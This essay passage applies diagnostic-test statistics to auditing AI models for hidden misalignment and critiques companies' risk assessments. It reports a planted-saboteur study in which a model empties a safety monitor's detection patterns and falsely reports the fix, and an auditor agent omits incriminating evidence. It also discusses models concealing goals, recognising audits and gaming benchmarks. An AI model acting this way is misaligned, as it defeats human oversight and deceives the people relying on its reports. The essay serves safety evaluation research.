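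Hui and Walter's method also requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations. The infected people in a sanatorium were presumably sicker than those in a school district, so their infections may have been easier to detect. A clearer example is the tuberculosis skin test, which Ling and colleagues expected to have a specificity of 96% to 99% among health workers in India, who get a tuberculosis vaccine once at birth, but 55% to 65% among health workers in Portugal, most of whom had been vaccinated later in life. If a developer compared ordinary traffic with conversations from people trying to break the model's safeguards, the base rates would differ, but one population would also contain far more look-alikes, so a test's specificity could differ too.

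*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) shows how much care the method needs even in favourable conditions. The researchers had results from five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, on samples from 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. One test was culture, one detected the bacterium's genetic material, and three detected its antigens, molecules that antibodies recognise. Five tests give 31 free frequencies, so the researchers could check whether a model fitted.

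Three models made different assumptions about the five tests' mistakes. The first assumed that the mistakes were independent, the second that they were related across all five tests, and the third that they were related only among the three antigen tests. All five tests were positive in 41 patients, but the first model predicted 34. The overall checks rejected the first two models and narrowly failed to reject the third, for which a finer check still found unexplained agreement within two pairs of tests. Under the third model, culture detects an estimated 82% of infections (95% interval 70% to 90%).

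A researcher who had stopped at the first model would have published estimates from a model that the data contradict. The data alone might not have led anyone to the third model, which Asselineau and colleagues proposed because they knew that the three tests detect the same kind of molecule. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite other studies that found that models with different assumptions about related mistakes can all fit well and still give different error rates. Some statisticians recommend at least ten tests to tell such models apart.

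Rare conditions make the problem worse. Of the 32 possible combinations of results in the campylobacter study, only 17 occurred, and only 10 occurred in three or more patients. All five tests agreed in about 90% of patients, so the disagreements that could distinguish the models came from few patients. About one patient in ten was infected in that study, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need a far larger sample to see the same disagreements.

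Statisticians can make the method more stable by fixing one of the unknowns at a value that good evidence supports. In their melioidosis study, Lim and colleagues set the specificity of culture at 100%, because the bacterium hardly ever contaminates a sample by accident. Across six different sets of three tests, their estimates of the share of patients infected ranged from 53% to 64%, compared with 37% by culture alone. For language models, a similar test might flag transcripts in which the model reads a log and then contradicts it. Few of those would be harmless, but the test would miss lies that the transcript contains no evidence of.

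A deeper problem is that the latent class is whatever the tests have in common. Asselineau and colleagues warn that this may be a related condition instead of the intended one, and they think the method works best for infections, where the bacterium is either present or not. If three tests all respond to text about deception, the analysis will estimate very precisely how well each one detects such text, and it will count a model reading about a fraud trial as a real case even if the model isn't deceiving anyone.

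### Planted cases

Unlike doctors, AI researchers can deliberately create the condition in a full-sized subject. They train a model to have a hidden goal or to sabotage its users' work, then ask auditors who don't know which model is which to find it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this at Anthropic. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extensive knowledge of the company's internal work. To make a saboteur, they instructed the model to sabotage tasks related to Anthropic and to plan the sabotage in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad and trained the model on what remained. Two saboteurs were trained on examples of subtle sabotage and one on examples of blatant sabotage. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic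 after seeing serious misconduct. Two other models had none of this training.

An automated agent tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, an engineer asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of patterns for detecting deception and self-preservation and reported that the service was fixed.

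A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. On its own, the automated agent identified only the blatant saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts were nearly always correct about the other two, but it left the incriminating examples out of its overall report, and its average scores did not separate these models from the harmless ones. The researcher found the examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

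Five models are too few to estimate an auditor's accuracy precisely. If an auditor catches three saboteurs out of three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. If it clears two harmless models out of two, its false positive rate could still be as high as 78%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% would take 29 saboteurs with no misses. Those saboteurs would also have to differ in relevant ways, since 29 models trained with the same recipe would be closer to one independent case than to 29.

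The main worry is that planted conditions are easier to find than natural ones. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes committed sabotage that could not have been an honest mistake. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Some models confessed their goal when the auditor supplied the opening words of a reply, but this may work only on models trained this way. The sleeper-agent probes have a similar problem, because the training itself may have made the hidden state so prominent.

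Some aspects of the test made the task harder. The two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, and one gave a plainly misleading report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs also didn't sabotage every task. On ordinary users' coding tasks, the two trained on subtle examples committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of cases.

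Even when researchers plant the conditions themselves, they only partly know which models have one. Training a model to sabotage doesn't guarantee that it will, so Treutlein and colleagues first checked on new tasks that the models trained to sabotage did so and that the harmless models never sabotaged blatantly. And a model without a planted condition may have a natural one. If an auditor flags it, the study will record a false alarm, even though the auditor may have found something real, as the misleading report suggests.

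Planted cases are therefore best at exposing a bad audit. An audit that misses a saboteur making no effort to hide has failed, whatever natural cases look like, and the automated agent failed in this way twice. Catching such a saboteur is weaker evidence that an audit is good. Laboratories handle a similar problem by diluting a sample until their test stops detecting the bacterium. Developers could plant a series of conditions, each less conspicuous than the last, and report where detection stops. As steps in that direction, Treutlein and colleagues suggest models that underperform only slightly, models trained to conceal their goal, and models that behave well whenever they recognise an audit. No single transcript would incriminate a model of the first kind, so auditors would have to compare average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated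 agents do well.

The study tested an audit based on behaviour. Analysts could use the same design to measure the sensitivity and specificity of causal analysis, provided that they don't know which models have the planted condition and that some of the models they examine are harmless.

### Prediction and repair

A diagnosis also gains support if it correctly predicts something that nobody has yet observed. In the invented backup case, the model may be concealing the failed copies, or it may have taken the instruction to mean that failures belong in a separate message. The analysts can give it a new task that clearly asks for failures in the report itself. The model should now list them if it misread the first instruction, but should often leave them out if it conceals failures.

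The analysts should first write down how often they expect omissions under each explanation. If they expect omissions in 70% of runs when the model is concealing failures and in 5% when it has misread the instruction, one omission multiplies the odds of concealment over misreading by 14. Repeated omissions on the same task don't each multiply the odds by 14, because the runs share any peculiarity of that task, so twenty different tasks would be better evidence than a hundred runs of one.

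Predictions can also be about things other than behaviour, such as training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, researchers suspected faulty training examples and then found them. It would be stronger evidence if the model stopped giving the Russian replies after being retrained without those examples.

A model's behavior may improve after a repair even if the suspected cause was wrong. A fever that goes away after antibiotics suggests a bacterial infection, but many fevers go away without treatment. Similarly, any further training may change how a model behaves, whatever the training contains. Suppose a repair aimed at concealment reduces false backup reports from 80 in 100 runs to 5. This result supports the diagnosis if the same amount of unrelated training leaves the number near 80, but is weak evidence if unrelated training also reduces it to 5.

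The repair may also remove only the behaviour that the analysts measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Analysts should therefore test a repaired model in situations that were not part of the repair or the original diagnosis.

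For some conditions, doctors can check a test against what happens later. Latent tuberculosis has no perfect test, but it can develop into active tuberculosis, which doctors can detect accurately by culture. They can follow people who test positive and people who test negative, and compare how many in each group fall ill. This comparison measures how well the test predicts illness, which isn't quite the same as how well it detects infection, since many infected people never become ill. Preventive treatment complicates the comparison further, because it can stop infected people from falling ill.

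A developer could go further and define the condition by its outcome, so that a model has a disposition to deceive if it deceives users in more than a stated share of specified situations. Causal analysis would then be one way of predicting behaviour rather than the reference standard, and the developer could compare its predictions with those of a probe or of a person reading transcripts. A probe that predicted deception well would be useful even if nobody could explain why it worked.

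Developers can run a flagged model in thousands of simulated situations without treating it first, but the results hold only for similar situations, and only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Defining the condition by outcome therefore replaces uncertainty about the model's internals with uncertainty about the choice of situations.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

These problems affect how companies judge their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It offers four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these particular models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. Based on each argument alone, it considers the conclusion unlikely or somewhat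 unlikely to be wrong. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they call the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but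 METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

METR's doubt is about sensitivity. Suppose an assessment clears 95% of safe models, and the chance that a model is dangerous is 10% before testing. A clean result lowers that chance to only 6.6% if the assessment also clears 60% of dangerous models, but to 1.2% if it clears 10% of them. The saboteur study is some evidence for the more favourable case, but only for models that don't hide. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

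Anthropic can reply that its conclusion doesn't depend on any single test. If each of its four arguments independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But the arguments may share a weakness, because Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment would be less reliable, and so would the company's experience with earlier models, to the extent that Anthropic judged those models by similar assessments.

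Jurkovic and colleagues based their own best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. This reasoning doesn't require a reference standard for misalignment, but it weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring capabilities correctly, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
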